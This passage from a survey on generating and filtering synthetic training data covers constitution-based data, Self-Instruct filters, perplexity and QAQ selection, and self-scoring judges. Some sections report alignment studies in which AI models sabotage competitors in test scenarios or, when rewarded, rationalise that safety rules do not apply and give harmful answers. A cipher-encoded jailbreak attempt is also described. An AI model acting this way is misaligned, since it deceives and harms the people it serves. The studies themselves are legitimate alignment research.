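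On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning and 7.37 after it. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained with more than a million human judgements, scored 6.88. On TruthfulQA, the share of Dromedary-2's answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.75 to 0.84. These comparisons of the same model before and after training are better evidence for principles than the original Dromedary gave. But Dromedary-2's answers still contained invented information and reasoning errors.

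The claim of minimal human supervision also needs correcting. The paper's comparison table lists six human demonstrations and no human preference judgements for Dromedary-2. Yet Sun and colleagues first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences collected by Anthropic. The questions came from existing datasets rather than from the model, including 90,000 from conversations that people had shared online.

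### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar process for the o-series, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without safety data, so the generator is much stronger than LLaMA-65B. For each prompt, OpenAI adds the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the policy then filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.

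Unlike Sun and colleagues, OpenAI keeps the reasoning in the training data. The model therefore learns the rules as well as the answers they lead to, and can recall a rule in a new situation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a pornography site. The model o1 decodes the message, works out from the policy that the user is asking for help breaking the law, and refuses.

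The judge is the other important addition. Self-Align relies on the model to follow the principles it names in its thought, whereas here a second model checks whether it did. This kind of filter could have caught the haiku or the missing request for clarification. But OpenAI uses the judge again as the reward model during reinforcement learning, so if it misapplies a rule, it will let faulty examples through and later reward the same fault.

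OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models both at refusing malicious prompts and at answering harmless ones. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filter.

Wang, Tu and colleagues soon applied the idea to open models such as DeepSeek-R1. In *STAR-1*, they used written policies and strict filtering to produce a safety dataset of only 1,000 examples. Long reasoning about the rules may not be necessary, however. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which training on simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

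### Principle-based data in 2025 and 2026

The rules have since become longer, and they now come with reasons. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude consisted of short, precise rules from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the current one includes an argument for every value or rule. Developers once pasted such a document into a prompt as a checklist. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the common practice now as splitting it into separate values or facts and generating many varied documents about each. Careful developers also remove duplicates and filter for quality.

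In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 extract principles from Claude's constitution, invent scenarios that put each principle under pressure, and draft conversations or stories in which an AI handles them well. Opus 5 then scored each document for quality and consistency with the constitution, and a filter removed the failures. Lowet and Kurzeja used the remaining documents, about 18,000, to train small add-ons for models of up to 8 billion parameters. This is distillation, because a much stronger model wrote the data.

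Lowet and Kurzeja also ran a control that Self-Align lacked, using almost the same pipeline on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical values. Training on the constitution data made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), while training on the control data made them less resistant. The effect therefore depended on the content of the principles, and not only on the polish of the generated text.

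Principles can also improve training data in ways that filtering cannot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor. Another model discarded every response in which the AI acted unethically. Training on the rest reduced misconduct on similar test scenarios only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then had Claude write responses with a few sentences about transparency, honesty and respect for rules in the prompt. They applied the same filter and removed the added sentences before training. With the best version of these sentences, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

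Every response in both datasets showed acceptable behaviour, so a filter on behaviour could not distinguish the datasets. Claude discussed its ethical reasons in the visible answer more often with the added sentences, whereas without them it could decline to cheat while hardly considering the ethics. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the datasets to the same size.

A second experiment complicates this result. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, again with a prompt encouraging answers in line with the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote each answer to fit it better. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. Prompting with the principles was not enough here, and most of the reduction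 came from revising the answers.

All these answers came from a model that was already well trained, so the results may not carry over to a weakly aligned one. However, Kutasov and colleagues used a base model to write one dataset of fictional stories. The prompt presents the constitution, introduces a story supposedly written by Claude about an AI that lives up to it, and ends with the title, after which the base model writes the story. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, though less than larger datasets later did. A base model can therefore write useful data under principles when the task looks like continuing a document.

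Stating the reasons for rules in the constitution may matter less than putting reasons in the answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answer questions with a constitution in its prompt. They kept only the examples whose reasoning and answer were both consistent with the constitution, then trained the model on them without the constitution in the prompt. This step came after training on documents about the rules and before reinforcement learning. They compared three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth. The resulting models differed little in tests of honesty and misalignment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that a specification's content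 had a larger effect. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their earlier training documents described.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether models would keep following the rules they were trained on when rewarded for breaking them. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, against 82 percent for the original gpt-oss-20b, but by the end the rates were roughly equal. In 92 percent of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training. A filter that checked only whether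 the reasoning mentioned the rules would have passed many of these answers.

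## Filtering by rules and text statistics

Judging whether an answer follows a written principle takes a person or a capable model. Simpler filters count words, compare strings, or use the probabilities a model assigns to a text. Self-Instruct used simple rules about words and strings. Wang and colleagues applied some of these rules to the instructions GPT-3 wrote, and the rest to the inputs and answers it wrote later.

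### Rules for instructions and answers

The first rule, used by Wang and colleagues, drops instructions that are too short or too long. The program that generated Alpaca's data, an adaptation of Self-Instruct, keeps only instructions of 4 to 150 words. A two-word instruction is likely to be a fragment, and in a 200-word one the model has probably continued past the instruction into other text.

The next filter rejects instructions that contain banned keywords, such as "image", "picture" and "graph", because a text-only model usually cannot do tasks that involve them. Alpaca's list has 18 entries, including "plot", "map" and "music". The filter matches words regardless of how an instruction uses them, so this list would reject "Summarise the plot of Hamlet", which a language model can do easily. It would pass "Describe what you see in this photo" because "photo" is not on the list.

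Alpaca's program also drops every instruction that begins with "Write a program". The model tended to add these words to existing instructions, which made it unclear whether the answer should be code or the result of running it. GPT-3 similarly answered a question about its salary with Python code.

Self-Instruct also has rules for inputs and answers, including one that removes any answer that merely repeats its input. Base models often fail this way, but repetition is sometimes correct. If the task is to correct a sentence's grammar and the sentence has no mistakes, the right answer is the sentence itself. Such cases may not be rare, since GPT-3 tended to write grammatical sentences as inputs for tasks that involved finding errors.

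Another rule removes exact copies, and a third removes examples that have the same input but different answers. Only the third rule has much bearing on correctness. If a model sorts the same three train times into two different orders, at least one order must be wrong. The rule makes less sense for open-ended tasks, because two different headlines for the same article can both be good. It can also rarely apply, because GPT-3 wrote only about 1.6 examples per instruction, and 44 percent of the examples had no separate input to compare.

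### Near-duplicates and ROUGE-L

Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, to find near-duplicate instructions, and they also used it to score the trained model. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as one of four measures for comparing machine-written summaries with human-written ones.

ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Call the number of words in that sequence L, and the lengths of the two texts m and n. The sequence makes up L/m of one text and L/n of the other, and ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which simplifies to

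ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", which has six words, and the model generates "Write a short poem about the ocean", which has seven. Both contain the words "write a poem about the" in that order, so L is 5 and the score is 10/13, or 0.77. A new instruction must score below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool, so the program rejects this one.

"Compose verses on the ocean" means nearly the same as the instruction about the sea, but the two share only the word "the", so it scores 2/11, or 0.18, and passes.

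The measure can also lead the program to reject a new task. "Translate the sentence into French" and "Translate the sentence into German" share four of their five words and score 0.8, so the program would add only the first one to the pool. Two instructions of average length, 16 words, must share at least 12 words in the same order before the program rejects the newer one.

The finished GPT-3 dataset still contained similar instructions after this filtering. Wang and colleagues identified the main verb and its object in about half of the instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14 percent of the whole dataset, or about 7,300 instructions with at most 80 combinations of verb and object. These instructions are not all duplicates, since two requests for a story can have quite different subjects, but many probably involve much the same kind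 of work.

The check also gets slower and harder to pass as the pool grows, because each new instruction is compared with more existing ones. The program needed roughly 1.4 billion comparisons for the 52,445 instructions that passed.

### How much the filters discard

A filter's yield is the share of generated pairs it keeps. Kim and colleagues report that Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, so it discarded about 58 percent, and that the discarded share grew with the dataset. These figures come from using ChatGPT as the generator, and a base model's yield may well differ.

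| Data | Generated | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, with ChatGPT | 24,000 | 10,000 | 42% |
| Dromedary, ordinary prompts | 267,597 | 191,628 | 72% |
| Dromedary, topic-guided prompts | 99,121 | 67,250 | 68% |
| Dromedary, longer answers in the second round | 366,718 | 358,777 | 98% |

Dromedary's yields measure something different from Self-Instruct's. Self-Instruct loses most of its instructions because they resemble earlier ones, whereas the first round of Dromedary's data lost pairs because of their answers and had an overall yield of 71 percent. Sun and colleagues say they filtered out low-quality responses, but they give no criterion. *Training Experiences*, the guide to Dromedary-2's code, lists a script that merges and filters the answers but doesn't give its rules either. Many of the failures may have been formatting errors, since the base model had to fit a thought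 and an answer into 256 tokens.

In the second round, the model no longer had to write out its thoughts, and it had 512 tokens for each answer. Sun and colleagues do not mention a filter at this stage. The missing 2 percent could be questions for which the model produced no usable answer.

Discarding so many instructions is expensive if each one costs money to generate, so Kim and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L limit from 0.7 to 0.85. They estimate that a limit of 0.7 removes about half of the instructions, and a limit of 0.85 about 20 percent. With the higher limit, the program rejects one of two 16-word instructions only if they have at least 14 words in common.

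The looser limit leaves more similar instructions in the dataset, so Kim and colleagues spread them out during training. They convert each instruction into a list of numbers, reduce the list to four numbers, and group the instructions by which of the four are positive, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groups. Each training batch of 16 examples takes one from each group, so similar instructions seldom end up in the same batch.

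A filter can discard most pairs and still keep many bad ones, so judging the remaining data requires the filter's precision, the share of kept pairs that are good. The reviewer who found problems in 46 percent of GPT-3's examples sampled from the finished dataset, after all the rules had run, so the rules' precision was only about 54 percent. The request to find the best-paid job candidate in a table without salaries and the faulty advice on buying a car with bitcoin had both passed every rule. The review can't show the filter's recall, the share of good pairs that it kept, because it included no discarded pairs.

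### Perplexity and clustering

Instead of looking for particular words, a filter can measure how predictable a text is to a model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the fine-tuning loss averaged over a text's tokens. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

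Garbled text has a high perplexity, so a filter can discard everything above some limit. This works less well on text the model wrote itself, because the model chose mostly likely tokens and its answers therefore have a fairly low perplexity whether they are right or wrong. The model also learns least from the pairs with the lowest perplexity, because their loss is already small.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several filters in I-SHEEP, a method that repeatedly has a model write and select data for fine-tuning its own base model. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B generated about 10,000 pairs per round. The perplexity filter removed pairs with perplexity above 50. A second filter, meant to keep the data varied, represented each pair by numbers from the model's last layer, grouped similar pairs into 3,000 clusters, and sampled from every cluster. A combined filter formed the clusters, then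 chose pairs with lower perplexity from each.

They tested the trained models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as a required word count. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every requirement under strict scoring:

| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 36.6 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| Clustering | 34.2 | 37.3 | 37.5 |
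| Clustering, then perplexity | 37.5 | 40.5 | 38.8 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so the drop with perplexity alone amounts to 18 prompts, and the combined filter's gain from the first round to the third is only seven. When the same answers were scored more loosely, the combined filter's score fell slightly, from 42.5 to 42.0 percent. The score with perplexity alone fell under both scoring methods. A model trained without these filters reached 37.5 percent in the third round, and models that scored their own data reached 41 to 42 percent.

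Liang and colleagues do not explain the decline. It may occur because each round favours text that the model already predicts well, so the next model learns from a narrower range of examples. Clustering would counteract this by keeping examples from every group. But a limit of 50 is so high that the filter may have removed few of the model's own pairs, in which case some of the difference is chance. IFEval is also a poor test of whether these filters removed wrong answers, because an essay full of errors can still have the required number of words.

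### Instruction-following difficulty

Perplexity alone doesn't show whether an answer has anything to do with its instruction. The instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD, compares the answer's perplexity with and without the instruction in view:

IFD = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 20 by itself and 5 after the instruction. Its IFD is 0.25, so the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict, and the model presumably has little to learn from the pair. If the perplexity falls only to 18, the IFD is 0.9. The usual method prefers scores just below 1, on the theory that these pairs are useful but still hard for the model. It rejects scores above 1, because the instruction then makes the answer harder to predict.

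This theory assumes that the answers are mostly good. If an answer is unrelated to its instruction, the instruction barely changes the answer's perplexity, so the score is close to 1 and the mismatched pair can look like a valuable, difficult one.

In *QAQ*, Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that selecting by this score worked less well than selecting at random on noisy programming data. They started with about 310,000 pairs that language models had generated, selected a quarter of them in various ways, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base on each selection. The model solved 66.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval+ when trained on the quarter chosen by IFD, and 69.5 percent when trained on a random quarter. IFD also did worse than random selection on MBPP+, another set of short programming problems, and on both benchmarks with a second programming dataset.

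### Predicting the question from the answer

QAQ, the alternative that Lei and colleagues propose, works in the opposite direction. It measures how much the answer helps a model predict the question:

reverse score = log(perplexity of the question) − log(perplexity of the question given the answer)

The model first assigns probabilities to the words of the question alone. A second prompt then gives the model the answer and asks for the most likely question, and the program records the probabilities the model assigns to the actual question. If the question's perplexity falls from 40 to 10, the score is log(40/10), or about 1.39.

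A low score often means that the question and reply don't belong together. In one pair, the question is "Hi!" and the reply starts with the stray word "compensated" before offering help with Python. The score is −0.13, so the reply made the question slightly harder to predict.

A very high score can also be a bad sign. Another question is about using Python to turn a "gritty sulla matrix" into a "supra array". These terms are nonsense, but the answer repeats them and adds ordinary code for applying thresholds to numbers. The question's perplexity falls by a factor of about 29 when it follows this answer, which gives a score of 3.37. An overlap filter for instructions would not help here, since a made-up question is unlikely to resemble any existing one.

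Lei and colleagues therefore avoid both extremes. An easily predicted question has little room to become more predictable, so they also divide the data into ten groups by the question's perplexity and rank the pairs within each group, from 0 for the lowest reverse score to 1 for the highest.

The final selection uses two models: DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base as the strong one and Qwen3-0.6B, about a tenth of its size, as the weak one. The models agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but Lei and colleagues look for the pairs on which they disagree:

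disagreement = rank by the strong model − rank by the weak model

A pair that ranks at 0.8 for the strong model and 0.3 for the weak one has a disagreement of 0.5. High disagreement is meant to identify pairs where only the strong model detects the connection between question and answer, which are probably valid but not trivial. The nonsense about the matrix should score near zero, because even a weak model can detect repeated words. QAQ keeps the quarter of the data with the highest disagreement.

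| Training data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 72.6% | 59.5% |
| Random quarter | 69.5% | 57.7% |
| Quarter chosen by IFD | 66.5% | 54.8% |
| Quarter with the lowest reverse scores | 67.7% | 54.8% |
| Quarter with the highest reverse scores | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| Quarter with the highest disagreement (QAQ) | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Quarter with the lowest disagreement | 67.1% | 62.4% |

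Training on the data QAQ selects nearly matches training on all the data, but the QAQ model solved just four more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems than the model trained on a random selection. Lei and colleagues trained each model once and, for programming, reported its best checkpoint. The result is clearer in mathematics, where QAQ scored 91.6 percent on 500 problems, compared with 87.8 for random selection and 90.6 for all the data.

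The explanation in terms of strong and weak models looks doubtful. The pairs with the lowest disagreement, which the weak model ranked higher than the strong model did, gave the best result on MBPP+. And when Lei and colleagues replaced the weak model with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is better at programming than the supposedly strong model, QAQ did as well or better on every programming benchmark. Disagreement between two models seems to identify useful pairs, but it is not clear why. The programming data came from models that already followed instructions, so the method may work differently on the output of a base model.

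### Why fluent errors pass

In the earlier example, the instruction was to sort three train departures, and one answer had the right order while the other had the last two times swapped. Both pass the rules on length, keywords and copying. ROUGE-L compares only the instructions, which are identical. The rule about conflicting answers will catch them if both are in the dataset, but not if the model wrote only the wrong one. Clustering would probably put both in the same group and could select either. The reverse score would hardly separate them, because it is about equally easy to guess from either that the question was about sorting times.

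Perplexity can sometimes help identify wrong answers. If the model can usually sort a list of three times, it will give the correct order a higher probability than the wrong one. In a long answer, however, one wrong fact barely changes the perplexity, which averages over all tokens. Suppose a 200-token answer contains a wrong year that takes up one token. The model gives the wrong year a probability of 0.01, where the right one would have had 0.5, and the other tokens are equally likely in both versions. The error multiplies the perplexity by 50^(1/200), or about 1.02. A few unusual but correct words could easily raise it more.

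The model that supplies the probabilities also makes mistakes. If it consistently missorts times, the misordered list has a lower perplexity than the correct one, and a filter that selects for low perplexity will keep the wrong list. The same happens with a misconception that is common in the model's training text. Using another model's probabilities helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistake. For the train times, a program can avoid the problem by sorting the three times and comparing the result with the answer.

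## Letting the model score its own data

A program can check whether three train times are in order, but it can't check a poem or a piece of advice. Developers often use self-scoring for such answers. The model in training, or an earlier version of it, rates its own candidate pairs, and a program keeps those with high ratings. A model that has just written a bad answer may well give it a good score. The filter can be wrong quite often and still be useful, though, as long as it accepts good pairs at a higher rate than bad ones.

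### Instruction backtranslation

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model generate only the instructions and used passages that people had written for the web as the answers. They called the finished assistant Humpback. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where researchers take real sentences in one language and have a model produce the sentences they might have been translated from.

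The method starts with 3,200 instruction-answer pairs from Open Assistant, a collection that people wrote and ranked. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA on these pairs to produce two models. The seed model answers instructions, and the backward model reads an answer and predicts the instruction that might have led to it.

The passages came from a large web crawl. Each was the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. Simple rules removed repetitive passages and those under headings such as "advertisement". The backward model then wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages. For example, it wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era" for a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts.

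Another passage is a company's description of its own sports coaching programme. The backward model wrote a request for it from the company's owner, who wants to know what to put in materials for parents. The passage makes little sense as an answer, because the assistant would be replying to the owner with the owner's own sales text.

As this example shows, backtranslation has different faults from Self-Instruct, where GPT-3 wrote decent instructions but often answered them incorrectly. A person wrote the answers used in backtranslation, so they can contain knowledge that the model lacks. The main danger is that the passage doesn't answer the instruction or isn't something an assistant should say. Any errors the web author made also remain.

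The seed model rates every pair from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA again on the human examples plus the best-rated pairs, had this retrained model rate all the candidates afresh, and trained the final Humpback on its selection. The second round of ratings gave these sets:

| Pairs | Number | Share of candidates | Average instruction (characters) | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
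| All candidates | 502,133 | 100% | 352 | 1,722 |
| Score of at least 4 | 195,043 | 39% | 206 | 1,985 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 41,821 | 8% | 115 | 1,663 |
| Human examples | 3,200 | – | 148 | 1,072 |

Humpback used the stricter set, since training on unscored candidates did not help. Even the selected passages don't sound much like an assistant, so each training example carried a label. The label was "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" for the human examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search" for the web passages.

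The 65-billion-parameter Humpback model beat Text-Davinci-003 in 83.7 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on about 9,000 human examples, won 71.8 percent.

### What the five-point scale measures

The scoring prompt defines each score from 1 to 5. A pair gets 1 if the answer is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, 2 if the answer covers most of the request without addressing it directly, and 3 if the answer is helpful but reads like an excerpt from a blog. A pair gets 4 or 5 only if the answer sounds as if an AI assistant wrote it for this user. The model gives a brief reason before the score.

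No level explicitly requires the answer to be true, though the top one comes closest by requiring expert knowledge. A false passage in the right tone could get 5, while a correct one in which the author mentions personal experience should get no more than 3. The scale is reasonable for human text, where the most likely problems are style and relevance, but it would be a poor way to judge answers that a model had made up.

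An error can easily go unnoticed in a well-organised answer, as in one example that Li and colleagues list as an improvement in mathematical reasoning. Jeff jogs twice around a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes and then 25, so his average speed is 8 miles per hour. The seed model counted only one lap and answered 4. The model trained with the selected pairs counted both laps but answered 13.33.

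### Precision and recall, worked through

To test the scores, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated 50 of them (20 percent) good and the other 200 bad. The reported precision and recall show roughly how many good and bad pairs each judge kept. The retrained model had a recall of 0.44, so it kept 0.44 × 50 = 22 good pairs. Its precision was 0.52, so it kept about 22 / 0.52 ≈ 42 pairs in total.

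| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pairs kept | Good | Bad | Share of bad pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 10 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | 3% |
| Retrained model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 42 | 22 | 20 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 52 | 46 | 6 | 3% |

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let g be the share of good pairs before filtering, r the recall, and f the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of bad pairs that the judge lets through. Out of N pairs, the judge keeps rgN good ones and f(1 − g)N bad ones. Precision is the good pairs kept divided by all the pairs kept, and N cancels:

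precision = rg / (rg + f(1 − g))

For the retrained model, the share of good pairs among those kept is 0.088 / (0.088 + 0.08), or about 0.52. The seed model discarded 91 percent of the good pairs, which makes it a terrible judge by most standards, but it also discarded 97 percent of the bad ones. A good pair was therefore about three times as likely to be kept as a bad one, and the share of good pairs rose from 20 to 44 percent.

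Low recall matters less when candidates are easy to generate. If a fifth of the 502,133 candidates were good, a recall of 0.09 would still leave about 9,000 good pairs. Low recall can still do harm if the judge consistently rejects one kind of good pair, because the model then never trains on that kind.

The result also depends heavily on g. With the retrained model's recall of 0.44 and false-acceptance rate of 0.10, a pool in which half the pairs are good would yield a set that is 81 percent good. If only 5 percent of the pairs are good, the same model would yield a set that is 19 percent good, which is nearly four times the pool's share but still leaves most of the set bad.

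These measurements are rough. The seed model's precision was calculated from only ten pairs, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.52 could easily be chance, though the rise in recall from 4 or 5 good pairs to 22 is probably real. The 250 pairs may not be typical either. The retrained model kept 17 percent of them but only 8 percent of the full pool. With a 10 percent false-acceptance rate, it should have kept about 10 percent of the pool even if every candidate were bad.

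A better judge also made only a small difference to training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small LLaMA model separately on 100 pairs chosen by each judge. The resulting model beat Text-Davinci-003 in 36 percent of comparisons when the seed model chose the pairs, 38 percent when the retrained model did and 41 percent when GPT-4 did. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

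### I-SHEEP's rounds of scoring

I-SHEEP relies on the model much more than Humpback does, because the model writes the answers as well as the instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes about 10,000 instructions, with some of Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks as examples, and answers them without any examples. In the first round this is the base model.
2. Simple rules remove obvious failures, and the same model scores the remaining pairs from 1 to 10.
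3. A program discards pairs that score below a threshold of 8.
4. Liang and colleagues fine-tune the original base model on what is left. The result becomes the writer and judge of the next round.

Restarting from the base model in each round worked better than continuing from the last trained model. In the third round, Qwen1.5-72B met every requirement in 41.2 percent of IFEval's prompts with restarts, compared with 38.6 percent without them. Pooling the data from all the rounds gave 37.5 percent.

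The model gives two scores, one for the quality of the answer and one for how well it follows the instruction. Liang and colleagues tested them separately on IFEval:

| What the model scored | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.7 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Quality | 37.3 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Adherence to the instruction | 35.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Both | 35.3 | 36.2 | 41.1 or 42.1 |

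The paper gives both 41.14 and 42.14 percent for the last cell. The higher figure is probably right, because 228 successes on IFEval's 541 prompts is 42.14 percent, while no whole number of successes gives 41.14. With either figure, using both scores gained about four points over no scoring by the third round, but nothing in the first two. Adherence did better than quality, which is unsurprising on a test of following instructions.

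The individual scores are often hard to defend. In one pair, the instruction was to add parentheses to 5 + 3 * 2 so that it equals 15, which is impossible because the only results are 11 and 16. The answer was "(15.5 + 3) * 2", and the model gave it 2 for quality but 9 for adherence. A sensible account of the strengths and weaknesses of self-driving cars, exactly as the instruction required, got 10 for quality but 2 for adherence. Another answer began by repeating the task and inventing guidelines for it, a typical base-model failure, and got 10 on both.

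Smaller models stopped improving sooner. On IFEval, models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters did best in the second round, the 32B model in the third and the 72B model in the fifth, at 44.6 percent. Some of these peaks are small, with the 4B model gaining only two prompts from the first round to the second. Over three rounds, the 1.8B model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell from 31 to 12 percent, so scoring its own data did not prevent it from losing knowledge, or at least the ability to state it.

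### When a model judges better than it writes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the judge's contribution from everything else that changes in training, such as learning the right answer format. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = average quality of the answers the judge keeps − average quality of all the answers

and they calculate it within each question before averaging. This detail matters because a filter can raise the accuracy of a whole dataset just by discarding the hard questions, without telling a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model writes 128 answers to one question and 64 are right. If it keeps 80 of them and 48 of those are right, accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent and the gap is 10 points.

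Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models, which makes their results especially relevant to weakly aligned generators. Nearly all the scoring methods gave small models such as Llama-2 7B no gain on mathematics. But even the smallest Qwen2 model gained 3.4 points by using the probability it gave to the word "Correct" with a well-chosen threshold. When larger models reasoned before scoring, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with training compute.

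On trivia questions, letting a model select among its own answers raised accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen2 model, including one that answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues argue that a model that lacks a fact can't check it either. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check, and only the largest models benefited. Qwen2-72B solved 9 percent of small puzzles, and the answers it selected were right 26 percent of the time.

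Within two or three rounds of training on self-selected answers, the gap fell almost to zero, whatever the size of the model. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected correct answers that were unusual. These results are consistent with the early peaks of most I-SHEEP models, though the largest kept improving for longer.

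Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the finding on trivia. They taught models invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them throughout training. Every model could recognise the facts before it could produce them, but the gap usually closed with enough training. Self-scoring can therefore help with facts the model has half learned, but helps little with facts it knows well or has never seen.

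They found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted 80 percent of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. With g = 0.5, r = 0.8 and f = 0.12, the formula gives a precision of 87 percent. But the wrong scores came from the researchers, and a model is likely to accept its own wrong answers more often. Song and colleagues tested models on wrong answers of that second kind, which may explain much of the disagreement.

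Facts that change pose a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both. A judge that accepts both answers would let outdated pairs through.

The judge's advantage over the writer may also be shrinking in newer models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured a judge's gain as its precision minus the writer's accuracy. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from another model family. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Qwen3 already checked its work while solving the problem in 96 percent of its outputs, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This difference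 explains most of the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who studied older models.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on its own verdicts about its answers with training it on true verdicts. In the test puzzles, the model must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0 percent of the puzzles before training, 40.7 percent after learning from its own verdicts, and 46.6 percent after learning from true ones. Self-judgement therefore delivered about 60 percent of the gain from true verdicts. The 1B model improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent. These models were instruction-tuned, so a base model might well do worse.

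Writing tasks have no answer key, but a gap seems to exist there too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could pick out stories better than the ones they wrote in a single attempt, and that the advantage grew with model size and the number of drafts. However, GPT-5.2 judged the stories, so the result could partly reflect preferences it shares with Qwen3.

### Preference for familiar and long answers

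Models tend to favour their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites experiments in which leading models both recognised and preferred their own outputs, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. A model may prefer its own answer because it is better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken this bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8 percent compared with hiding the names.

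The effect on self-scoring is not obvious, because the model doing the scoring also wrote nearly all the candidates. If a model added two points to everything it wrote, the order of the answers would stay the same and a higher threshold would correct for the inflation. Scores do run high, and Song and colleagues found that 10 out of 10 was the most common score for every model, so a threshold of 8 is less strict than it sounds.

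Self-scoring does harm when it inflates the scores of some answers more than others. Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a solution that resembled their own reasoning, and that stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. A filter with this bias keeps the model's typical mistakes and drops unusual answers, including correct ones. Humpback is less prone to this bias because people wrote its answers.

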